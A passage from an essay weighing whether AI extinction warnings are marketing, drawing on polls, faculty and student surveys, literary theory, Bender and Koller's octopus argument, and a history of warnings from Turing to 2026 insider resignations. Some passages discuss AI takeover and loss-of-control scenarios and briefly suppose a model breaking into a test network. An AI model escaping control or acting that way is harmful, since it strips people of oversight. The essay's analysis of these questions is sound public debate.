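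| Make tasks easier for people | 68% |

By the same arithmetic as before, at least 49 per cent of respondents thought the companies wanted both power and scientific advances. This poll concerned why companies promote AI, not why they warn about it. But it shows that people can attribute a selfish motive to a company without concluding that everything else about it is false.

The CBS News figures also cover education, but only for white respondents. Among them, 82 per cent of those with a four-year degree said the companies wanted power, against 79 per cent of those without one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Those with degrees were clearly more likely to say the companies wanted to make tasks easier, at 75 per cent against 64. These figures don't show that going to university makes people cynical about AI companies. Politics mattered more, with 86 per cent of liberals saying the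 companies wanted power, against 75 per cent of conservatives.

That political gap is some evidence against the idea that suspicion of the companies usually leads people to dismiss the danger. Liberals were the most suspicious in May, yet in September the more liberal candidate's voters were more worried about extinction. However, comparing groups across two polls can't show what any individual thinks.

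Support for regulation is weaker evidence about what people believe. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said that AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Someone could hold both views while worrying only about their job. *AI message testing August 2026* (Engagious, 2026) tested political messages and found that respondents supported six safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The messages had cited warnings as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks, but this did not make the worry seem plausible. People who tell pollsters they support testing AI models may be expressing ordinary prudence.

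### Reasons in people's own words

The Politico poll is also limited because it gave respondents the word "marketing". Some of the 26 per cent may never have thought of the warnings that way until a pollster suggested it. Open-ended questions avoid this problem because people have to supply their own reasons.

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked such a question in 2023, shortly after the extinction statement. A majority of Americans agreed with the statement, and about a quarter disagreed. Rethink Priorities then sorted the reasons people gave for disagreeing. The most common, given by a little over a third of them, was that other problems, such as climate change, deserved priority. Somewhat under a quarter rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Others said that AI wasn't a threat yet or that people would keep it under control. The companies' motives were not among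 the leading reasons.

So in 2023 most ordinary sceptics don't seem to have thought the warnings were hype. They just ranked AI below other problems. A critic who calls doom a distraction from climate change shares that ranking, but he also makes a claim about who benefits from the distraction. These results are three years old, and the marketing explanation has had plenty of publicity since.

Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) used a similar method more recently. Between 23 March and 3 April 2026, the firm asked 1,087 adults open-ended questions aloud, then recorded, transcribed and categorized their spoken answers. When asked broadly how they felt about AI, Americans said they used it and saw its potential, but concern was widespread. These answers don't show how many would bring up marketing if asked about extinction warnings. Repeating the Rethink Priorities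 exercise after the events of September 2026 would be more useful.

### Professors and students

None of these polls identifies people with humanities degrees. Most of the evidence about this group comes from universities, where researchers have asked professors and students about AI in their own work.

*College Faculty Perceptions of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* (Angehr, Bloem and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 3,000 American college teachers, conducted between June and August 2025 for the College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test. The researchers asked teachers how they felt overall about AI in higher education and, separately, whether they had used AI for any purpose in their academic role. The table compares the answers for eight of the twelve fields for which the researchers give figures.

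| Field | Negative about AI in higher education | Have used AI in their work |
|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 73% |
| History | 58% | 78% |
| Humanities | 58% | 77% |
| Social sciences | 51% | 81% |
| Natural sciences | 41% | 77% |
| Mathematics | 34% | 74% |
| Computer sciences | 27% | 84% |
| Business and communications | 25% | 88% |

The first column supports part of the premise. Negative feeling about AI is much more common in English, history and the humanities than in computing or business. The gap of 41 percentage points between English and business is far too large to be chance, and much larger than the 15-point gap between teachers at the most selective colleges and those at colleges that admit everyone.

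The pattern is less clear in the second column. Historians were more likely than mathematicians to have used AI, even though they were far more likely to feel negative about it. One reason may be that a third of all teachers had used AI to detect plagiarism or other dishonesty, and teachers in fields with more written assignments were more likely to do so. An English professor who runs every essay through a detector counts as an AI user even if she dislikes AI.

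The question about sentiment was also specifically about higher education. At least 88 per cent of teachers in English, history, the humanities and the social sciences said their students were using AI to write essays or papers. A mathematics professor summed up the difference as "Not a problem for math. Big problem for the humanities." A teacher who has to read machine-written essays has good reason to answer negatively, but we could not infer from her answer whether she thinks AI could cause human extinction.

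Watson and Rainie's *The AI Challenge* reports a survey of 1,057 college teachers that the American Association of Colleges and Universities and Elon University conducted in autumn 2025. They call the sample non-scientific because it consisted of teachers the association already knew, and they warn against generalizing from it. Among arts and humanities teachers, 40 per cent did not use generative AI, compared with 28 per cent of social scientists and 26 per cent of the whole sample. Two-thirds of the arts and humanities teachers expected AI to do their students' careers more harm than good over the next five years.

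The College Board's figures imply that about 23 per cent of humanities teachers had never used AI at work, well below Watson and Rainie's 40 per cent. The surveys sampled different people and asked different questions, and someone who has only run a plagiarism detector might report using AI in one survey but not in the other. Humanities teachers probably use AI less than their colleagues in computing or business, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

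In one survey, humanities and arts students were much more likely than other students to say they never used generative AI. The blogger levon003 (2026), in *Research paper*, reports figures from a preprint by Eleanor Henricksen and John Gallagher, who surveyed 329 undergraduates in spring 2026. Of the 59 humanities and arts students, 29 (49 per cent) said they never used it, compared with 22 of the other 270 students (8 per cent). Because the humanities and arts group was small, its true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 62 per cent, but even the low end is far above 8 per cent.

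The same blogger wonders how much of this is "expressive responding", which means answering to make a point rather than to report a fact. If using a chatbot is embarrassing in an English seminar, some students will deny doing it. The figure would then be a poor measure of behaviour, though still a fair sign of what students in the department think they ought to say.

A few surveys have asked students about extinction itself. In a 2024 survey of 326 Harvard undergraduates, almost nine in ten used generative AI, and about 40 per cent agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many of the students who agreed must therefore have been users. The survey is dated and Harvard undergraduates are an unusual group, but the results suggest that surveys should ask about extinction separately.

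### Disliking AI and dismissing its dangers

Disliking AI, not using it, doubting its abilities and dismissing its dangers are four different attitudes, and people combine them in many ways. Humanities professors who dislike AI don't necessarily think the danger is hype.

Angehr and colleagues quote some teachers who illustrate this. A modern languages professor called generative AI something "built by huge capitalist corporations out of theft" and warned that it might put people out of work. The professor strongly dislikes AI, but the worry about jobs assumes that the software can do them, or at least do them well enough to satisfy an employer. A history professor, who has apparently tried the software, doubted its ability, having found no use for it that didn't mean spending time checking "middling summaries". Such doubt isn't confined to the humanities, since a computer science professor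 also reported serious trouble trusting AI because of its errors.

Not using AI is a poor indicator of fearing it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that half of Americans said they were worried about AI in August 2026, as did 48 per cent of daily users. Use and approval can move in opposite directions. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that Americans were using AI more while their views of it soured. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. Yet CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) notes that younger people reported using AI more than older people did in earlier CBS News polls.

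Doubting what AI can do is closer to dismissing its dangers, because the extinction scenario requires a very capable machine, but smaller disasters don't. If a hospital lets an unreliable program control drug doses, the program's errors put patients in danger. Someone who thinks chatbots are stupid could therefore reject the extinction scenario and still fear how companies will use them.

Disliking AI might make people more willing to believe it is dangerous, just as we tend to believe bad things about people we dislike. The teachers Watson and Rainie surveyed were gloomy about AI, and only 4 per cent thought it would have little effect on teachers. Fifty-five per cent said it was "very necessary" for them to teach about whether humans can control generative AI tools, and another 26 per cent said "somewhat necessary". Control could mean something as modest as stopping a chatbot from insulting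 customers. But teachers who thought loss of control was just marketing would probably not want to spend class time on it, except perhaps to debunk it.

The College Board found that 66 per cent of English professors feel negative about AI in higher education, but we can't infer from this whether they believe extinction warnings. They might be unusually likely to dismiss the warnings because they dislike the companies and think little of the product, or unusually likely to believe them because they already think AI is doing great damage.

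### The missing question

These surveys support the claim that people who teach or study the humanities tend to feel worse about AI in education and, with some exceptions, to use it less. None of them links a humanities degree to the view that extinction warnings are marketing. Humanities-trained people may be especially likely to hold that view, but showing this would require other evidence.

Published essays that call the warnings marketing are a poor guide to who holds that view, because people who write essays for a living tend to have studied the humanities. Of a hundred hypothetical newspaper columnists, eighty studied the humanities and twenty studied something else. If a quarter of each group thinks the warnings are marketing, twenty of the twenty-five columnists who say so will have humanities degrees. Someone who reads only their columns may conclude that a humanities education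 makes people suspicious, although in this example it makes no difference. Most of the columnists who take the warnings seriously also studied the humanities.

In a better survey, researchers would ask graduates what they studied and then ask about each part of the hype reading separately. Do AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say? Do the warnings help their companies make money? Whatever the leaders' motives, how likely is AI to cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control? Someone who agrees with Seymour could then say that the leaders are sincere and that the warnings are profitable. The researchers would also ask about politics, age and use of AI, and compare humanities graduates with other graduates instead of with the whole population. Otherwise they might mistake the effect of going to university, or of being liberal, for the effect of studying the humanities.

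An ordinary national poll would include too few humanities graduates to show whether they are much more or much less suspicious than other people. If one adult in twenty-five has a humanities degree, a poll the size of Politico's would reach about 80 of them. If 26 per cent of those chose the marketing answer, the margin of error would be nearly ten points in either direction. If the true figures were 36 per cent for humanities graduates and 26 per cent for other graduates, a survey would need about 330 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

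The researchers could also vary who gives the warning. A randomly chosen half of the respondents would read it from the head of an AI company, and the rest would read the same words from a scientist with no financial stake in the industry. If humanities graduates gave the executive's warning much less weight than the scientist's, they would be reacting to his sales motive. If they gave both warnings equally little weight, that motive would be very unlikely to explain their doubt, and the researchers would have to look for another reason, such as disbelief in the danger itself.

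## Why an education in the humanities might favour this view

Even if a good survey found that humanities graduates were unusually likely to call extinction warnings marketing, we would still want to know why. The reason might be how they learned to read, what they think meaning is, their memories of earlier technology, threats to their jobs, how little they use the software, or loyalty to people like themselves.

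A good explanation has to identify something more common among humanities-trained people than among everyone else. Engineers and historians both saw cryptocurrency crash, so the crash alone can't explain why they disagree about AI risk. The explanation also has to show why people conclude that the risk is hype, since many people dislike AI without thinking that its makers are faking their fear.

Even a correct explanation of why people hold the hype view wouldn't show whether the view is right. Rejecting it because its holders learned to be suspicious in a literature seminar would be another case of the genetic fallacy.

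### Reading for hidden motives

In a 1965 book on Freud, the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur grouped Freud with Marx and Nietzsche as a "school of suspicion". He thought all three wanted to reduce "the illusions and lies of consciousness" (quoted in Felski, *Suspicious Minds*, 2011). Scholars call their approach the hermeneutics of suspicion (hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation). In *The Hermeneutics of Suspicion* (2005), Brian Leiter, a philosopher who defends the approach, gives the example of a politician who calls an inheritance tax an immoral "death tax". A suspicious reader asks what makes the politician believe this and whom the belief serves, rather than starting with whether the tax is moral.

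Ricoeur also described a hermeneutics of trust, in which the reader expects the text to reveal something worth knowing. Rita Felski, a professor of English at the University of Virginia, thinks literary scholars have come to rely too heavily on suspicion. She compares the suspicious critic to a detective who presumes guilt and works back from clues to a culprit. With practice, she says, this way of reading becomes second nature. In *The Limits of Critique* (2015), she finds the same habit among anthropologists, art historians and legal scholars.

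A reader with this habit hears Altman say that AI might end civilization and asks what he gains by saying so. OpenAI needs a great deal of capital, so an answer comes easily. The reader also gets some satisfaction from seeing through a statement that others took at face value.

But distrusting a speaker doesn't settle what to believe instead, so suspicion need not lead to the view that AI risk is hype. People who distrusted tobacco companies concluded that cigarettes were more dangerous than the companies admitted. A reader suspicious of Anthropic could likewise wonder whether the risk is higher than its employees say. The same reader could also notice that Nvidia's chief executive, who accused Amodei of fearmongering, sells the chips and stands to profit if people stop worrying.

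The French sociologist Bruno Latour worried that suspicion could discredit sound science. In *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (2004), he quotes a newspaper editorial about Frank Luntz, a Republican strategist who conceded that the scientific debate on global warming was closing against his side, but advised politicians to keep making "the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". Latour was alarmed because he too had spent years drawing attention to the lack of scientific certainty, though his aim was to free the public from claims accepted as facts too early. Now he saw a danger in "an excessive distrust of good matters of fact". He also found popular social critique uncomfortably similar to conspiracy theories. In both, people first disbelieve what they hear, then blame powerful, hidden agents.

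Latour still valued critique, but he wanted critics to get closer to the facts. *Has Critique Run out of Steam?*, a later reply with nearly the same title, defends critical research on public discourse and insists on precise empirical work.

The comparison with climate change only partly fits AI. Luntz was helping politicians resist a conclusion that most climate scientists accepted, whereas researchers do not broadly agree that AI will cause extinction. Much of the alarm about AI also originates within the industry itself. Latour's worry applies better to narrower findings. If an independent laboratory reports that a model broke into a test network, a reader who replies that AI people always exaggerate has dismissed the result without examining it.

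Felski and Latour describe how scholars write and argue, but neither measures how a humanities degree affects students. Felski says she isn't diagnosing anybody's state of mind, and she agrees with the critic Helen Small that work in the humanities is more often descriptive, appreciative or imaginative than critical. Humanities scholars have themselves attacked the habit of suspicious reading. Daniel London dates the revolt to the early 1990s, when the literary scholar Eve Sedgwick called such reading rigid, cruel and politically ineffective.

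Researchers could test this explanation by asking literature students about AI warnings when they arrive at university and again when they leave. If the students were already suspicious on arrival, the degree would have attracted suspicious people rather than made them suspicious. Anyone who attributes people's belief that AI risk is hype to their education is also practising suspicion, by looking for a cause those people didn't mention.

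### The octopus and the parrot

Some scholars doubt AI because they think the nature of language prevents software trained on text from understanding anything. This objection doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

Bender and Koller's 2020 paper on natural language understanding (NLU), *Climbing towards NLU*, gives the best-known version of the argument. It defines form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth, and meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language. The paper treats this relation as a set of pairs, each made up of an expression and a communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to achieve by using the expression. "Open the window!" is paired with the wish that somebody should open an actual window. Understanding an expression means working out the intent from it.

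Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean any system trained only to predict strings of text. The training data contain expressions but not the intents that go with them, so Bender and Koller conclude that such a system can't learn which intent belongs to which expression, however much text it processes.

They illustrate the point with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is very good at spotting patterns, and in time he can predict how B will answer almost anything A says. Then he cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

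As long as A is chatting about her day, she may not notice. When she sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus can't build one, because he doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. He replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to reply to such messages, and A finds this sensible because she assumes that B meant something by it. Finally a bear chases her, and she begs for advice on making a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

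One objection is that text carries more information about the world than the story suggests. In an experiment published in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and altering this internal record changed the moves it predicted. Bender and Koller could rightly answer that a board position isn't a communicative intent, but the experiment suggests that a model may learn useful facts about a world it has never seen, whether or not we call this understanding.

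Bender and Koller's argument also covers fewer systems than readers tend to assume. It is about systems trained only to predict text, whereas developers now also train chatbots on images, on people's ratings of their answers and on whether the computer code they write runs. Bender and Koller allow that text-only models might become part of a machine that does understand.

Theories of meaning seem to affect what some scholars think of AI. For *Visions of Disciplinary and Education Futures with Generative AI*, Solyst, Ko and Shapiro interviewed 17 scholars from 15 disciplines at a large American public university. A linguist complained that language models are "just models of the distribution of word forms" and that everyone pretends they are something else. A designer objected that a model flattens centuries of material into one snapshot and hides where it came from. Solyst and colleagues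 conclude that the most sceptical scholars cared less about what the software could do than about whether anyone should use it.

This is the most direct support for any of the explanations, because the scholars gave these reasons themselves. But Solyst and colleagues found no clear link between discipline and attitude, and the most optimistic visions came from people in the arts. They chose scholars who were already prominent in discussions of AI, and they asked about research and teaching, not extinction. Microsoft and Google helped fund the study.

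Even if Bender and Koller are right that a model understands nothing, it could still be dangerous. Suppose the telegraph on A's island also opens a dam's sluice gates whenever a certain phrase arrives. The octopus doesn't know what a dam is, but if the patterns lead him to send that phrase, the valley floods. Companies now connect language models to email accounts and computer networks, where a string of text can set off an action without any human reading it first.

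Bender herself has warned about harm from systems that understand nothing. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) compare a language model to a parrot that joins words according to how often they occur together ("stochastic" means governed by chance). They hold that readers supply the coherence, as A does with the octopus. They therefore expect people to trust fluent text too readily and others to exploit that trust. As an example, they cite a study of extremism in which GPT-3 produced a confident question-and-answer text about a Russian mercenary group.

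None of that amounts to extinction. A critic who concludes that AI can't threaten humanity because it doesn't understand must also assume that a system without understanding will never become competent enough. Bender and Koller believe something close to this, since they expect the octopus to fail as soon as a task requires reasoning about the real world. That is a prediction about performance, so tests can refute it even if philosophers never agree about meaning. GPT-2 failed the bear question, but today's chatbots can give A some usable advice. A critic who answers every new test result with "it's only a parrot" has moved from a theory of meaning to capability denial, which means denying that a system can do a task despite tests showing that it can.

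### Promises that failed

Many people first heard of ChatGPT just after they had stopped believing technology companies. Facebook had renamed itself Meta in October 2021 to promote the metaverse, a virtual world that most people never visited. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks later. Truthout's *AI Hype Is the Product and Everyone's Buying It*, an extract from Bender and Hanna's book, notes that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had also led a $580 million investment round in the AI company Anthropic.

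AI had also disappointed people. In the same month, Meta released a model called Galactica online, saying it could summarize academic papers and solve mathematical problems. Scientists showed that it invented citations, and Meta took the demo down after three days. That Thanksgiving, Musk announced that Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" mode was available, and within hours a Tesla using it was involved in an eight-car pile-up.

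Learning from such a record is reasonable. If nine of the last ten revolutions announced by Silicon Valley came to little, one in ten is a fair starting estimate for the next, but a person who never revises that estimate will miss the revolution that does happen. The record is also one of promises. Cryptocurrency's promoters did not claim that it might kill people, so its crash is better evidence about how far to trust a forecast of enormous profits than about how far to trust a warning.

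A humanities or social science education could affect the lesson people draw. Someone who has studied the history of industry may look first at who owns a technology and who regulates it. Alexandra Samuel, who writes about technology and work, reasons this way. She thinks companies lose little by calling their products so powerful that they need regulation, because two decades of weak technology regulation suggest that governments won't manage to regulate them. Her experience has taught her to doubt the companies' motives, but she also says of the warnings, "Maybe they're right!"

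Some critics distrust AI companies because they have worked at one. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, announced on 2 December 2020 that Google had fired her after a dispute over the parrots paper, according to Tech Brew's *Emily M. Bender Talks Large Language Models* (2021). Google said she had resigned. Hanna also worked on that team. People who have watched a company fall out with its own critics have good reason to doubt what it says about caution. But Gebru trained as an electrical engineer, so her distrust isn't evidence about the humanities.

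### Jobs and copyright

Generative AI competes with people who write, translate and illustrate for a living, and companies trained it partly on those people's work. When the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members in January 2024, 36 per cent of translators and 26 per cent of illustrators said they had already lost work to it. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, or about $3,000 a book. Generative AI has also affected teachers. A philosophy professor told Solyst and colleagues that students' cheating was "demoralizing".

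A novelist whose book an AI company copied without asking will probably doubt its chief executive when he says he worries about humanity. She has seen how the company behaves when being careful costs money. She may also resent hearing about disasters in 2035 while her own complaint goes unanswered. Both reactions favour the hype reading, because the first makes the executive seem insincere and the second makes his warning seem like a distraction.

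But losing work makes it harder to believe that companies overstate what AI can do. A translator whose clients have switched to software knows that somebody finds it good enough. She could reply that they accepted worse translations to save money, and she may well be right. A classicist in the same interviews asked, "Why would I use something that's worse than me?" A publisher might use it if it cost a hundredth as much.

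Computer programmers also face competition from AI, so a threatened livelihood doesn't distinguish the humanities from computing. Comparing people within the humanities would be better. If threats to income lead people to see AI risk as hype, commercial translators should hold that view more often than archaeologists, who are still needed to excavate sites. Researchers could test this with a fairly small survey.

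### Little practice with the software

Someone who last tried a chatbot in 2023, and saw it invent a quotation, will probably find talk of superhuman machines absurd. A chemistry professor who would have called the software "garbage" a year earlier told Solyst and colleagues of a complete change of mind. An economist wanted to do more with AI but didn't have the time. A scholar of human-computer interaction thought that many colleagues were experimenting with it in private and were too ashamed to say so.

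Teachers in the humanities use AI somewhat less than other teachers, with exceptions, and many see it mainly in their students' essays, which is a misleading way to judge it. Suppose thirty students hand in essays written by a chatbot, ten of them clumsy. The teacher catches those ten and gives the other twenty good marks. As far as she can tell, every machine-written essay is clumsy. The classicist said that such work is "very, very, very easy" to spot and always mediocre. She may be right, but she can't know how many she has missed.

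Lack of practice with AI could explain why people underestimate what it can do. It doesn't explain as well why they think the warnings are insincere or profitable, because people don't learn a chatbot maker's motives by using the chatbot every day. It also doesn't explain the best-known critics, since Bender and Koller typed the bear question into GPT-2 themselves.

People's beliefs about AI might also affect whether they use it. Samuel complains that if AI is the next existential threat, "people of good conscience" have a reason not to use it. If that is right, some people avoid AI because they believe the warnings. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could give a random half of a group of graduates a month's free use of a current model, then ask the whole group whether AI companies are sincere, whether they profit from alarm and how dangerous AI is.

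### Taking sides

Psychologists call the tendency to accept or reject evidence according to what one's group believes "identity-protective reasoning". An English professor, for example, can have more to lose from disagreeing with her friends about AI risk than from being wrong about it. Her opinion has no effect on whether extinction happens, but if her friends think that only gullible people believe in killer robots, she could lose their respect by saying she believes in them.

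Dan Kahan, of Yale Law School, and his colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this. They gave 1,111 Americans the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Patients did better without the cream, since 84 per cent of them improved, compared with 75 per cent of those who used it, but the cream looks effective if one doesn't work out the percentages. People who were good with numbers were more likely to get this right.

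Kahan's team then presented the same kind of table as evidence on whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. This time people did better when the correct answer suited their politics, and the political gap was widest among those who were good with numbers. Kahan concluded that these people used their skill to find the flaw in results they disliked. If he is right, someone trained in interpretation might likewise find hidden motives only in statements she already wanted to reject.

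Later work has weakened the most striking claim here, that cleverness makes political bias worse. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans, though people may still favour their own side.

In 2022 Matthew O'Shaughnessy and colleagues published a survey of about 3,500 American adults, in which values such as individualism and egalitarianism helped to predict attitudes towards using and governing AI. They didn't ask whether people thought extinction warnings were marketing. The finding is also a correlation, which would appear even if people had simply reasoned from different values.

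Group loyalty can explain the view that AI risk is hype only if the humanities have a shared position to protect. Some critics certainly have a community. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna say that group chats in which friends made fun of the hype kept them going through hostile replies. One of these chats led to a podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, in which they mock examples of hype. They say they base their criticism on linguistics and sociology, and they describe their opponents as admirers of tech leaders who appeal to "a particular type of nerdy masculinity". A student who likes these critics may start mocking the same people before she has looked at the evidence.

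People who fear AI belong to communities too. A researcher who told his housemates at an AI safety organization that the risk of extinction was a sales pitch would suffer socially for it. Researchers could test the group loyalty explanation by showing humanities graduates identical evidence about AI, and telling half of them that most people in their field accept it and the other half that most reject it. If the graduates followed whichever majority they were told about, group loyalty would be influencing their views.

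### Philosophers and engineers

Philosophers helped found the study of existential risk. Nick Bostrom published an influential paper on the subject in 2002, set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the danger of AI to a wide audience. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within the next century at one in ten. Anyone who argues that a humanities education leads people to dismiss the danger has to explain why these philosophers took it seriously.

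One possible explanation is that Bostrom and Ord also had scientific training, Bostrom in physics and computational neuroscience and Ord in computer science. Another is that they belong to analytic philosophy, where people usually set out an argument's premises and ask whether they are true, whoever proposed them. The suspicion Ricoeur described has had more influence in literature departments. If the second explanation is right, "humanities" is too broad a category, because it includes some people who insist on assessing the argument itself as well as those who taught readers to look for the motives behind it.

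People without a humanities degree also see AI risk as hype. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said in 2023 that large technology companies were stoking fears of extinction to get rules that would hurt open-source competitors. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award for his work on neural networks, called the fear of AI taking over the world "preposterously ridiculous", though he was denying the danger more than making a claim about marketing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI Snake Oil, are computer scientists. Inexperience with the software can't explain their views, and literary theory is unlikely to.

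Some evidence from scholars' own accounts supports the explanation based on the theory of meaning, but very few scholars have given such accounts. Psychologists have tested identity-protective reasoning, but mostly on subjects such as gun control. Suspicious reading, failed promises, threatened jobs and lack of practice may also lead people to see AI risk as hype, but these explanations are plausible guesses, and several could apply to the same person.

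A survey that grouped everyone in the humanities together might find them no more suspicious than anyone else, because philosophers who agree with Ord could offset literary critics who don't.

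## The case that the warnings are sincere

Mathematicians were describing the danger of AI in the 1950s, before AI companies had any products, which suggests that the companies did not make it up to sell them. Some of the people who later took up the mathematicians' worries founded those companies.

### Warnings without a product

Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the modern computer, gave a talk in Manchester in 1951 about what would happen if engineers built machines that could think. He said the machines would soon outstrip us, because they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", he said, though he didn't explain how they would do it or what would happen to us.

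The American mathematician Norbert Wiener was more specific in the journal *Science* in 1960. He argued that computers work so fast that people may not notice a mistake in a machine's instructions until the damage is done. He said they had better be sure that the purpose they give it is "the purpose which we really desire". He compared the danger to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and doesn't know how to stop it. The broom has no wishes and floods the house by following orders. So Seymour's objection that language models have no real goals doesn't apply to Wiener's warning, which requires only a badly chosen instruction and a machine that people can't stop in time.

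Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, published a refutation in *Science* the same year, arguing that a machine has no will and does only what people have programmed it to do. IBM sold computers, so in that exchange the side with a commercial interest was playing down the danger.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on German codes with Turing during the war, explained in 1965 how machines might get so far ahead. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and said the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that he attached a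 condition, which was that people could still control the machine. His paper opened by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early. But according to the writer James Barrat, Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction".

By the early 2000s a few people were working on the problem full time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, started a non-profit institute in 2000 to build superhuman AI quickly, but within a few years he decided that such AI would be extremely dangerous unless somebody first worked out how to control it. Bostrom's best-known example, from 2003, is a larger-scale version of Wiener's broom. A machine's owners tell it to make paper clips, and it turns the Earth into paper-clip factories. Neither man had an AI product, though both needed donors who shared their concern.

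### The worriers start companies

Shane Legg discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", ten months before he and others announced OpenAI. Amodei, then at Google, co-wrote a 2016 paper on preventing accidents with AI. In 2021 he and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

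Legg's thesis is the hardest of these to explain as hype, since he was a graduate student with no company valuation to protect. Altman's blog post is weaker evidence because he may already have been thinking about starting an AI lab.

Critics reasonably reply that a sincere belief can still serve a business. Investors may even have helped to select it. If ten founders held ten honest opinions about AI, investors might back the two who thought it would be the most powerful thing anyone had ever built, for good or ill, and the other eight would run out of money. Nobody would have lied, but the people running the industry would hold the opinions that raised the most capital. The history is therefore strong evidence against the claim that executives made the danger up, but very weak evidence against the claim that it has been useful to them.

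### Hinton, Bengio and the people who left

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the early work on neural networks, the kind of software behind today's chatbots. Hinton left Google in May 2023 and said he did so to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He also told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. Bengio remained a professor in Montreal and later founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to design safer AI.

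Both men have something at stake. Bengio has to raise money for LawZero, and a scientist who says his invention could end civilization is also saying that it matters a great deal. But neither depends on selling chatbots, though both still work with people who do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists Hinton and Bengio as co-authors, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

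Independent experts still disagree about the chance of catastrophe. LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, but *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists his estimate as zero, Hinton's as about 50 per cent and Yudkowsky's as almost 100. Hinton told the BBC in December 2024 that the chance was 10 to 20 per cent within thirty years. Since his own figures differ so much, we shouldn't read much into the exact number.

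Some former employees risked their own money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep the shares. His refusal was a costly signal, an act that suggests a stated belief is sincere because it would be expensive for someone who did not hold the belief.

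SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of video interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research conducted with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including Kokotajlo. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at at least ten per cent, which he called absurdly high, and said he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced it. His colleague Mary Phuong encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and many of them work on safety teams, so the interviews show that some insiders hold these concerns but can't show how many do.

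### September 2026

Jacob Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. On 8 September he resigned and explained why on X. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Coxon said that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and are more frightened in private. If he is right, their public warnings understate their fears, whereas a sales pitch would exaggerate them.

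A researcher who resigned from Anthropic thought that both it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were behaving irresponsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he also urged other researchers to call for different conditions.

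Two people who still worked at Anthropic then publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger leads its research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above ten per cent. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said he was speaking only for himself and wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that pattern exists, it could support either side of the argument, because senior employees tend to know more about unreleased models and also own more shares.

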